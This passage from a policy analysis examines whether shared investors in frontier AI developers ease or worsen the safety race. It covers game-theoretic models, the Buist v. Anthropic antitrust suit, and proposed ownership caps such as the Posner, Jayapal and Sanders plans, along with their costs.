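At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can persist. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm's future profits are worth 16% more if both keep to the safe pace than if both race, but a leader that slows down alone loses about 1.5%. A shared investor could help by assuring each firm that the other would slow down too. If the risk is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms have less need for an investor to restrain them.

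### Cooperation and shared gains

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each gains by cutting corners. Five things make cooperation more likely:

- trust that the others will cooperate
- a large gain if everyone is careful
- a small loss for a company that is careful alone
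- a small gain from exploiting others' care
- a large loss if nobody is careful

Common ownership would mainly affect the third and fourth. Suppose two developers each earn $60 billion if both are careful and $30 billion if neither is. If only one is careful, it earns $20 billion and the careless one earns $70 billion. Whatever its rival does, a developer earns $10 billion more by being careless, but its carelessness reduces the rival's profit by $40 billion. Managers would therefore choose to be careful if the weight they put on the rival's profit (κ) were above 0.25. Anthropic's κ toward OpenAI is roughly 0.10 to 0.16 even if control follows shareholdings, which would be too low in this example.

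Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. They also mention that developers could agree to distribute the winner's economic gains. Such an agreement would give each developer an interest in its rivals' success, much as a shared stake might, without giving an outside investor influence over all of them. OpenAI's charter goes further in one respect, by committing OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to start helping it. But Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the charter doesn't define such a project.

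Newer proposals rely on intermediaries. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes a go-between that would arrange for developers to share computing power, data and intellectual property. Because this cooperation would also speed up progress, the go-between would charge a fee calculated to cover the extra risk of catastrophe. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that developers form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it. If members had to pay for one another's accidents, each would have a reason to check the others' work.

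None of these arrangements needs a common shareholder, so a cap would leave them available, but they might not hold. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the research literature, found broad agreement that competition undermines safety precautions, but disagreement about whether cooperation can be enforced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

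### How shared investors could add to the danger

The largest shared investors in AI sell chips and cloud computing, so they may lose more from a slowdown than they gain as shareholders. Suppose a slower race made a disaster less likely and so raised the value of OpenAI and Anthropic by $50 billion each, but cost Nvidia $10 billion in chip profits. Nvidia owns about 4% of OpenAI and 2.6% of Anthropic, so its shares would gain about $3.3 billion, a third of what it lost on chips. A venture fund doesn't sell chips, but it usually has to return money to its own investors within a set period, so it may also prefer early sales to a long delay.

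Leaks through investors could help developers copy each other faster. In the race model, when both teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety of 0.6. If a leaked training method cuts its lead to 0.3, its safety also falls to 0.3.

The newer models are more favorable to openness. In Gan's model, developers slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings at once, because nobody can get ahead. That is very different from a leak to one rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to maintain when progress is hidden, since a firm that abandons it can build a lead before its rival notices. An investor might therefore help by confirming that both firms had slowed down, but would probably do harm by passing on training methods, and both kinds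 of information can come up in the same meeting.

Common ownership also concentrates influence. An investor with real power over three developers could make them all adopt a good safety practice or all make the same mistake. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes a similar trade-off in concentrated markets. A few large producers may give more weight to safety risks because they face less pressure to launch quickly. But they may also gain too much influence over their regulators, and a fault in one widely used model could affect much of the economy. The paper is about the number of producers, but its argument about influence over regulators applies at least as well to an investor with money in all of them.

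A fall in one developer's value could also hurt another through a shared investor. Amazon's shares and notes in Anthropic were worth almost $290 billion at the public offering price. If Anthropic lost half its value, Amazon would lose about $145 billion, perhaps just when OpenAI was counting on the $35 billion that Amazon has conditionally promised it. Amazon might still pay, because it has large profits from other businesses, but a developer left short of cash might cut safety work before it cut the products that bring in revenue. A cap would weaken this link, though a general loss of confidence in AI would hurt both developers even if they shared no investors.

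### What shared investors have done

In June 2026, Amazon warned US officials about Anthropic's Fable 5 model, a documented case of a shared investor raising a safety problem. But Amazon did not use any shareholder right to do this, and it may have had other motives.

Google and Nvidia, which also hold stakes in more than one developer, joined Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Gan explains that the accord commits the signatories to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Google and Nvidia signed as AI and chip companies, so the accord is weak evidence of what they want as shareholders.

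Shared investors' money has mostly helped developers go faster. For example, part of Amazon's financing for Anthropic depends on computing milestones, which rewards expansion. These terms don't show that Amazon asked anyone to skip a safety test, and Anthropic wanted the computing power anyway.

The states that sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street over coal allege that these shared owners pressed the whole industry to produce less for the sake of the climate. If that is true, it suggests that shared owners could also press AI developers to slow down for the sake of safety. But Vanguard settled by promising not to press companies to cut emissions, and other funds may conclude that asking competitors to hold back is risky even for a good cause.

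### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on September 18, 2026, alleging that the four developers illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The suit, in a federal court in Northern California, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs say slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable, and they want a court order against the alleged agreement and triple damages for a nationwide class of subscribers.

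The alleged agreement centres on an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on September 12. According to the complaint, as described in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" and the heads of the other three developers expressed support the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs say the coordination began in July, when leading developers signed a statement about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

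The complaint relies on public statements rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses. Stan quotes its claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the company didn't need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

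The plaintiffs argue that competitors are not allowed to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted by CBS News. They don't claim that the safety worries are fake. But they would have to prove that the competitors agreed to slow down, and public support for a slower pace is not necessarily an agreement.

Felstead explains that the antitrust risk of a slowdown depends on its form. A developer that pauses on its own makes no agreement, so section 1 doesn't apply. If developers sign a contract to pause together, a court might find that they restricted output, which courts usually condemn without weighing the benefits. If each instead promises an independent auditor that it will pause when any developer's model fails a safety test, a court might be more willing to weigh the benefits. A pause that the law requires does not violate antitrust law.

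Coordination through owners would meet the same objection. An investor could get OpenAI to promise a delay if Anthropic did the same, then bring back Anthropic's reply. The developers would have reached the same agreement as if they had talked directly. If the investor pressed each developer separately and promised neither anything about the other, an agreement between them would be harder to prove. But the investor could still face a claim under section 7 of the Clayton Act, the law at issue in the coal case, for using its shares to reduce competition.

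The risk under section 1 of the Sherman Act is lowest if managers slow down because they know their owners also hold shares in competitors, and nobody discusses it. There would then be no agreement to challenge. The share purchases could still violate section 7 of the Clayton Act if they substantially lessened competition, and slower improvement is the kind of harm the Buist plaintiffs describe. The safety case for common ownership therefore depends on an effect that competition law exists to prevent.

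Some cooperation avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to slow down. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, Felstead notes. A law requiring every developer to pause under set conditions would also avoid the problem, and it would apply regardless of who owned the developers. The US government showed little interest in such a law in September 2026, when President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware.

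### What evidence would decide the question?

Researchers would first need to know whether competition shortens safety testing. They could compare how long developers test a model before release when a rival has just launched one and when no launch is near. If testing time doesn't change, there is little racing for shared investors to reduce. If testing is shorter after a rival's launch, researchers could then compare rivals that share large owners with rivals that don't. Google and xAI are one pair to study, and more may appear as developers merge or list their shares.

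Board papers, investors' letters and funding contracts would show what owners ask for. A payment tied to a launch date or computing use favours speed, while one tied to passing a safety test favours caution. It would be especially useful to compare the terms a developer accepted from shared investors with those it accepted from investors with no stake in a rival. The Buist case could reveal some of these documents if it gets far enough that the companies must hand over internal records.

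Longer testing alone would not show that common ownership made AI safer, because a developer facing weak competition might take longer over everything, including its safety research. Gan's results suggest measuring both how fast models become more capable and how much computing power goes to safety. Common ownership would look protective if developers with more of it advanced more slowly without cutting their safety work, and harmful if they advanced just as fast and put less computing power into safety.

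## Could a cap be written for frontier AI developers, and what would it cost?

The most detailed plan for capping shared investors, proposed by Posner and colleagues in 2017, concerns large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard. It would let an investor in a concentrated industry either own any amount of one firm or own parts of several totaling no more than 1% of the industry. Representative Pramila Jayapal's newer framework covers AI companies directly but leaves most of the details open.

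### One firm, or 1% of the industry

The 1% limit applies to an investor's share of the whole market, not to its stake in each firm. That share is calculated by multiplying the investor's stake in each firm by the firm's market share and adding the results. For example, a fund that owns 2% of a firm with 30% of the market and 1% of a firm with 20% of the market owns 0.6% + 0.2% = 0.8% of the industry, which is within the limit.

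Posner and colleagues didn't want to cut small firms off from capital, so they count several small firms as one. An investor can own any amount of several firms if the firms' combined market share is no larger than the HHI divided by 10,000. Suppose four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The HHI is 3,000, so the threshold is 30% of the market. An investor could own all of the two smallest firms, but an investor with shares in both the largest firm and any other would have to meet the 1% limit.

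The FTC and the Justice Department would publish a yearly list of the industries covered, mainly those with an HHI above 2,500. All the funds that one company manages would count as a single investor. The two agencies could adopt the plan without Congress, as an enforcement policy under section 7 of the Clayton Act. Investors who complied would be safe from government lawsuits, though perhaps not from private ones.

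The choice of one firm came from a simulation in which four equal firms each have a manager with 1% of the shares, and five funds each own 4% of every firm. The MHHI delta is then 7,407. If each fund moves its money into two firms, the delta falls to between about 1,900 and 2,500. If each fund invests in a single firm, it falls to zero. In a second simulation with funds of different sizes, a 1% limit left a delta of 119 and a 2% limit left 243. All these figures depend on the assumption that control follows shareholdings, so they are a poor guide to Anthropic.

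An index fund company could own any amount if it became purely passive. It would have to stop talking to managers, vote its shares in the same proportions as everyone else's, and trade by public rules that leave it no discretion. The whole company would have to commit to this, so a firm that also picks shares for some clients would not qualify.

### A 15% safe harbour

Rock and Rubinfeld consider the 1% limit far too strict because they are not convinced that fund managers with 6% or 7% of each airline have raised fares. They would instead protect investors from antitrust liability if those investors hold no more than 15%, have no board seat and take part only in "normal" corporate governance, such as voting and discussing executive pay or succession.

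A settlement with the hedge fund ValueAct suggests where normal governance might end. ValueAct bought shares in the oil service companies Halliburton and Baker Hughes and encouraged both boards to complete their planned merger. It paid $11 million to settle a claim that it should have reported the purchases. It also agreed not to propose changes to either company's pricing, production capacity or output without first going through the notification process.

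Rock and Rubinfeld mainly object that the 1% limit would make today's index funds impossible unless they took the passive exemption, which they probably would. The funds would then vote in proportion to other shareholders, which would give those shareholders more power. If funds with 20% of the votes copy everyone else, a shareholder with 10% effectively has 12.5%. Managers in a dispute with an activist investor would also no longer have to persuade the funds. Posner and colleagues expect more supervision from funds that choose one firm instead, since a fund with 16% of one company has more reason to supervise it than a fund with 4% of each of four companies. They accept that such a large shareholder might mistreat smaller ones.

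Every venture fund invested in Anthropic would fit under the 15% threshold, since each owns less than 5%. Amazon, with 14.6%, and Google, with 13.4%, would too, but Rock and Rubinfeld designed the safe harbour for institutional investors, and they support closer scrutiny when a company buys shares in a competitor.

### The National AI Charter framework

Jayapal released her framework on October 1, 2026. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Companies would have to seek approval again every ten years. They could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. They also could not run search engines or social networks, or own businesses in sectors such as retail and banking. The framework would also prohibit "interlocking executive boards, cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals", Broadband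 Breakfast reports.

Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) presents these terms as a way to separate AI companies from "Big Tech monopolies". When an interviewer asked on December 1 whether Amazon Web Services would have to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, Jayapal said it would, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026).

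The ban on cross-equity stakes seems to cover AI companies that own parts of each other. On that reading, it would apply to Google's stake in Anthropic, and to Amazon's and Nvidia's if cloud and chip companies count as AI companies. It would not apply to a venture fund with shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The published description gives no minimum percentage, so a 0.1% stake might be as unlawful as a 14% stake.

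Separation could even increase common ownership. If Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft each turned their AI business into a new company and gave the shares to their own shareholders, an index fund that owned 7% of each parent would receive 7% of each new AI developer.

Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, and the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, have praised the framework, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. President Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, oppose legislative restrictions on the AI industry in general. Nobody appears to have published a detailed criticism of the framework's ownership terms. The most specific criticism so far is Broadband Breakfast's observation that the framework doesn't define an AI company or explain how the restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures.

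### Who would have to sell?

The simplest model to test is the EU's rule for credit rating agencies. Applied to AI, it would bar anyone who owns a set percentage or more of one developer from owning that much of another. The middle column of the table counts only issued shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. The last column also treats the AI businesses that Google, Amazon and Microsoft own outright as stakes in a developer. The calculations use Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share and OpenAI's February 2026 valuation of $840 billion, as given in *The Shape of the Money* (Jordamøn, 2026).

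| Rule | Only shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX count | The three companies' own AI businesses also count |
|---|---|---|
| 1% cap | Amazon, Google and Nvidia would sell; Microsoft and a few funds might | The three would sell at least $480bn of Anthropic and OpenAI shares |
| 5% cap | Nobody yet; Amazon once it owns about 6% of OpenAI | The three would sell about $360bn |
| 10% cap | Nobody | The three would sell about $205bn |
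| Control of two developers | Nobody | Nobody |

If only shares in the three companies count, a 5% cap would let even Nvidia keep its full stakes, since it owns just under 4% of OpenAI and roughly 3% of Anthropic.

No fund among the 95 or so investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic would have to sell either. It is uncertain whether any fund that owns parts of both OpenAI and SpaceX would have to, because the sizes of many of those stakes are unknown.

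Even a 1% cap would miss most funds. Iconiq and Lightspeed, two of the largest outside funds invested in Anthropic, each hold only about 1% to 2% of it, according to *앤트로픽 '몸값' 2조달러 기대…지분 1%만 가져도 27조원* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of New York Times reporting. Iconiq got its OpenAI shares when OpenAI bought a much smaller company, so that stake is probably well below 1%. Altimeter's $2 billion bought about 0.2% of Anthropic at the May 2026 valuation.

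The rule that Posner and colleagues proposed gives a similar result. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the whole market, with the respective shares of 37% and 63% that their revenue in the third quarter of 2026 suggests, Amazon would own about 9.9% of the industry, Microsoft about 9.5% and Nvidia about 3%. All three would have to limit themselves to one developer or sell most of what they own. Iconiq would be near the limit. A fund with 0.2% of Anthropic and 0.5% of OpenAI would own about 0.3% of the industry and could keep both stakes.

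A rule that covered only controlling stakes would leave every known holding in place, because Amazon and Google don't control Anthropic and Microsoft doesn't control OpenAI. To make every fund invested in both developers give one up, a legislature would have to forbid investors from owning even one share in a second developer.

### Which companies count as rivals?

The table's last two columns show that the list of rivals matters more than the percentage. A 5% cap would require no sales today if Google, Amazon and Microsoft count only as investors, but about $360 billion of sales if they also count as developers.

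Google should count as both an investor and a developer. It owns all of Gemini, so it has a stronger reason than any fund to want Anthropic to win fewer customers. A cap that didn't count Google as a developer would restrict an investor with 6% of two developers while allowing Google to own 13.4% of Anthropic. The case for including Amazon and Microsoft depends on whether their own models can compete with the best, which can change with a single release.

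A threshold based on computing power would be easier to apply. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Bernie Sanders, covers models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and companies with more than $200 million in AI revenue. It also covers anyone who distributes or sells such a model, so a cap that used this definition would treat a cloud company as a developer for selling Claude.

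Widening the list would extend the cap to index funds. A fund with 7% each of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft would exceed a 5% limit in three developers, even though it never chose to invest in AI. Rock and Rubinfeld ask how a rule should treat firms with many products. Posner and colleagues answer that an investor must comply in every industry a firm belongs to, so if Delta Air Lines bought Coca-Cola, Delta's large shareholders could not own big competitors of either. Under that approach, a large shareholder in Alphabet might have to avoid its competitors in search, advertising and cloud computing as well as AI.

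The market-share formula has a different gap, because a new laboratory with excellent researchers but no sales has a market share of zero. An investor could own half of that laboratory without adding to the investor's total. This helps start-ups raise money, but the formula leaves out the competitors that might matter most in a race to build better models.

### What counts as a stake?

A cap on voting shares would not affect Amazon's and Google's holdings in Anthropic, while a cap on capital alone could miss an investor whose shares carry extra votes. Northwest Airlines, for example, once bought about 14% of its rival Continental with shares that carried more than half of the votes. A drafter can cover both cases by applying the limit to an investor's share of capital or votes, whichever is higher.

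Convertible notes such as Amazon's, which gain and lose value with the shares, should count as shares. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft counted as developers, a 5% cap would make Amazon sell about $106 billion of Anthropic shares if its notes were excluded and roughly $230 billion if they were included. The rule would also have to cover derivatives, contracts that pay out according to a share's price, because Rock and Rubinfeld point out that funds could use them to match the gains and losses of an ordinary shareholding without getting any votes.

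A computing contract is harder to express as a percentage of ownership. A regulator could borrow the FCC's test for broadcasters and set a lower ownership limit for investors who are also important suppliers. For example, an ordinary investor might be allowed to own 5% of a second developer, while one that provided more than 15% of that developer's computing power might be allowed only 1%. Both limits are invented, and a regulator would need confidential data to apply the second. The test would still miss a supplier that owns no shares in the developer it supplies, such as SpaceX, which supplies Anthropic.

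### Index funds and foreign investors

A cap would probably need to exempt index funds once developers are large enough to join the main share indexes. The exemption that Posner and colleagues describe is strict enough to remove most of a fund's influence, but BlackRock could not use it without giving up or separating its other business. A drafter could instead exempt individual funds, which would be easier to comply with but weaker, because one company's staff might still speak for all its funds.

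A US cap would also have to apply to investors such as Abu Dhabi's MGX, Singapore's GIC and Japan's SoftBank. American officials can't easily punish a foreign state's fund, but they can require the developer to withhold the fund's dividends and votes until the fund complies. Two funds that belong to the same government should count as one investor, because otherwise the government could use each fund to invest in a different developer.

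If the cap covered only American developers, an investor could still own large parts of an American developer and a French or Chinese competitor. If it covered every developer in the world, regulators would need ownership records that many countries don't publish.

### A public fund with half of every developer

Sanders's bill would make each AI company give newly issued shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of the company. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The fund would be the largest shared investor of all, so any general cap would need to exempt it.

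If control followed shareholdings, the fund would raise Anthropic's κ toward OpenAI from between 0.10 and 0.16 to about 0.95, and the two companies would behave almost as if they had merged. To prevent this, the bill would forbid the fund's managers to use their votes in any way that coordinates competitors, and require them to promote fair competition and publish their votes every quarter. These duties address open coordination, but the fund would still lose on one holding whenever the other took its customers, and its representatives on the two boards would know that.

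Under the same bill, an AI company could not be "held by any entity engaged in any business other than" AI. This may be the strictest ownership rule yet proposed for the industry. The bill doesn't define "held". If the word covers any shareholding, the rule would exclude Amazon, Google and perhaps every pension fund, but if it means control, Amazon could keep its stake.

American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, objects that every new issue of shares would dilute existing holders, because the public fund must always keep its half. A developer that sold 100 million new shares to investors would have to give the fund another 100 million for free. For a company that needs new money every year, that could cost far more than losing a few shared investors.

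### Existing holdings and time to sell

A government could exempt stakes that investors already own. This would avoid forced sales, but it would preserve the overlap that led to the cap and protect Amazon and Google from newcomers who wanted to build similar positions. If the cap applied to existing stakes, investors would need a realistic deadline. The Sanders bill allows only 90 days to separate AI companies from other businesses, while some of the agreements that prevent Anthropic's shareholders from selling last up to a year after the offering.

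Posner and colleagues expect forced sales to cause little disruption. A fund that sells its shares in one airline would buy more of another, so each seller should have a buyer. They add that if share prices did fall permanently, part of the fall would reflect the loss of profits that the firms had been making from weak competition.

The first argument doesn't fit AI well. Under the widest version of a 5% cap, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to sell about $360 billion of shares, and no similar group of investors would have to buy them. Anthropic's public offering, the largest ever, raised roughly $93 billion, excluding the private sale. Selling over several years would be safer. Each company could also hand the shares to its own shareholders, which requires no buyer. An index fund with 7% of Amazon would then receive about 1% of Anthropic.

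Forced sales would also give the buyers of Amazon's Anthropic shares the votes that Amazon gave up, though the founders would keep their majority.

### The cost in capital

In OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each, Jordamøn reports. Amazon and Nvidia also own parts of Anthropic, so a strict rule limiting each investor to one developer would have put $80 billion of the $110 billion in doubt. A 5% cap would have left OpenAI only about $8 billion short. At the round's valuation, Amazon could have invested up to about $42 billion and Nvidia its full $30 billion.

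A cap would not eliminate all the funding from shared investors. An investor that can back only one developer may put more into it, and SoftBank was willing to invest heavily in OpenAI without a known stake in Anthropic. Public markets have also become an alternative for companies that can list their shares. But an investor forced to choose need not pick the weaker developer. If Amazon and Nvidia both picked the same company, a cap meant to protect competition could leave its rival without enough money to compete.

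Almost any cap would favor developers inside large companies, because they don't depend on outside investors. If a rule stopped Google from buying more Anthropic shares, Google could put the money into its own models. Microsoft and Amazon might do the same. That would create more competitors if their models were good, but otherwise it would just leave two existing ones with less funding. Siegler describes the big technology companies' stakes as hedges on their own AI work. Without those stakes, the companies would have more reason to make that work succeed.

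New laboratories could also lose investors. Under a rule against any second holding, Sequoia could not back a start-up that might one day compete with OpenAI. The industry-wide 1% formula is less restrictive, because a fund with 0.5% of Anthropic could own 20% of a start-up with 1% of the market and use only about half of its allowance.

### The cost to savers

Ordinary savers would probably lose little by holding fewer companies. Posner and colleagues cite research finding that a portfolio of one randomly chosen stock from each of 49 industries gives more than 90% of the available protection against risk. They estimate that their rule would reduce that protection by at most 1%. In their calculation, typical yearly swings in a portfolio's value rise from 15% to 15.25%. For the saver, that is about as bad as losing 0.04% of the portfolio, or $40 on savings of $100,000. A saver who wanted to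 own shares in every company could buy funds from two managers.

Rock and Rubinfeld reply that spreading risk and matching an index are different services. People buy an S&P 500 fund to get the return of the S&P 500. If an AI developer made up 3% of an index and doubled in value in one year while the other stocks stayed flat, a fund barred from holding it would miss three percentage points of return. AI developers have become so valuable that excluding one could affect a fund's return more than the older research suggests. An index exemption avoids nearly all of this cost.

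### Milder rules

A disclosure rule would be the least burdensome option. Each developer could report to a regulator every investor that owned at least 0.1% of it and also owned part of a listed competitor, counting notes and pooled vehicles. That would reveal the size of most venture stakes, which nobody outside the companies can now measure. It would not change investors' incentives, and a founder who already knows about an investor's other holdings would learn little from it. But a legislature needs these figures to choose sensibly between 1% and 5%.

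A ban on shared directors and observers would not affect Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, but it could stop a venture firm from attending two developers' board meetings. Applying it only to the largest developers would let start-ups keep the advice of directors who serve on several boards.

Information barriers suit suppliers better, because a cloud company must know some of a customer's plans to serve it. A regulator could require barriers and outside audits, but the barriers would still be weakest among senior executives.

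A legislature could also limit what shared investors do rather than what they own. The ValueAct settlement offers a model, and an AI version might bar an investor in two developers from proposing prices, computing budgets or release dates to either. Compliance would be hard to check because most of these conversations are private. Without an exception, the rule could also stop an investor from asking a developer to delay a release for safety reasons.

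None of these milder rules removes Google's financial interest in Anthropic's success. A narrow cap that forbids a frontier developer to own more than 5% of another could do so without affecting the venture funds. Google would have to sell about $93 billion of Anthropic shares, and Anthropic would lose one of the few investors able to buy $10 billion of stock at a time.
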